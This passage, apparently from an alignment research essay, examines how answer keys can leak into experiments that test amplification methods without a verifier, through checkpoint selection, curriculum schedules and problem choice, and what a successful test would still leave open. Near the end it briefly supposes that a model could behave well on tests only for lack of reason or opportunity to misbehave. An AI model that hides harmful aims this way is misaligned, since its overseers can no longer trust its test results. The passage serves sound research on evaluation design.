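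Researchers can also use true accuracy to choose which version of a model to keep. Sun and colleagues chose theirs using validation problems from all five levels, including the two whose answers they kept out of training. Lee and Liang also used problems with known answers to choose theirs. Choosing the best of 16 saved models conveys at most four bits of information, but that can be enough to change an experiment's conclusion. The vote-trained models that Shafayat and colleagues studied improved for hundreds of steps before they collapsed, so anyone with an answer key could have stopped training when accuracy peaked and reported a success.

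The same applies to decisions about when to make the problems harder. Lee and colleagues used a faster schedule to cut the rounds needed for ten-digit multiplication from 41 to 19, but acknowledge that it relied on test accuracy, which would not normally be available. Zhang and Parkes let their model move on to longer sums once it was accurate enough on held-out problems. If they scored those problems against the true totals, a verifier determined when the model moved on.

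The choice of problems can also reveal information about the answers. Lee and Liang took questions from a collection that came with answers and set the answers aside. But somebody has already solved such questions, and they are usually clear and have a single short answer. The planted errors have the same weakness, since overseers would know there is exactly one fault to find. Including some programs with no planted error, without telling the overseers how many, would partly fix this.

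Perfect lookups, like those in the 2018 experiment, could also introduce a verifier. In the proposed design, the overseers can look up only a function's text, and they or X must work out what it does. If they could run the function, each run would be a small verifier.

Finally, people learn from results. Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they could discover which strategies worked. The effect seems to have been small, as accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the work. Still, in a strict test, overseers should practise on a different task, and researchers should develop the method on a different task too. If researchers change the method after a poor score and rerun the experiment on the same problems, they are using the verifier to choose the method. They could develop it on faulty programs,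 for example, and then test it once in another field, such as finding the first invalid step in a long proof.

### What a clean success would leave open

The location of a planted error doesn't depend on anyone's values, whereas the choice between two transit plans does. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists two basic difficulties for methods like IDA: choosing a suitable target for alignment and confirming that the method comes close to it. The proposed experiment avoids the first by using a target that everyone accepts. Zhang and Parkes give a related warning that self-training could amplify a model's biases in fields less objective than addition.

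An extra test could cover part of this gap. Two groups of overseers would decide which of two faults to repair first, one group prioritizing security and the other user convenience. If each group's X made the choices that its own overseers would make on new programs, it would have learned their values as well as the facts. But neither this test nor any verifier could show which group's priorities were better.

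The experiment would also reveal little about whether good aims survive training, because rare disasters hardly affect accuracy. Even a thousand tests with no harmful behaviour would only rule out, with 95% confidence, rates above about 0.3%. A model might also behave well on faulty programs because they give it no reason or opportunity to misbehave, so a test of its aims would need situations designed to provide both.
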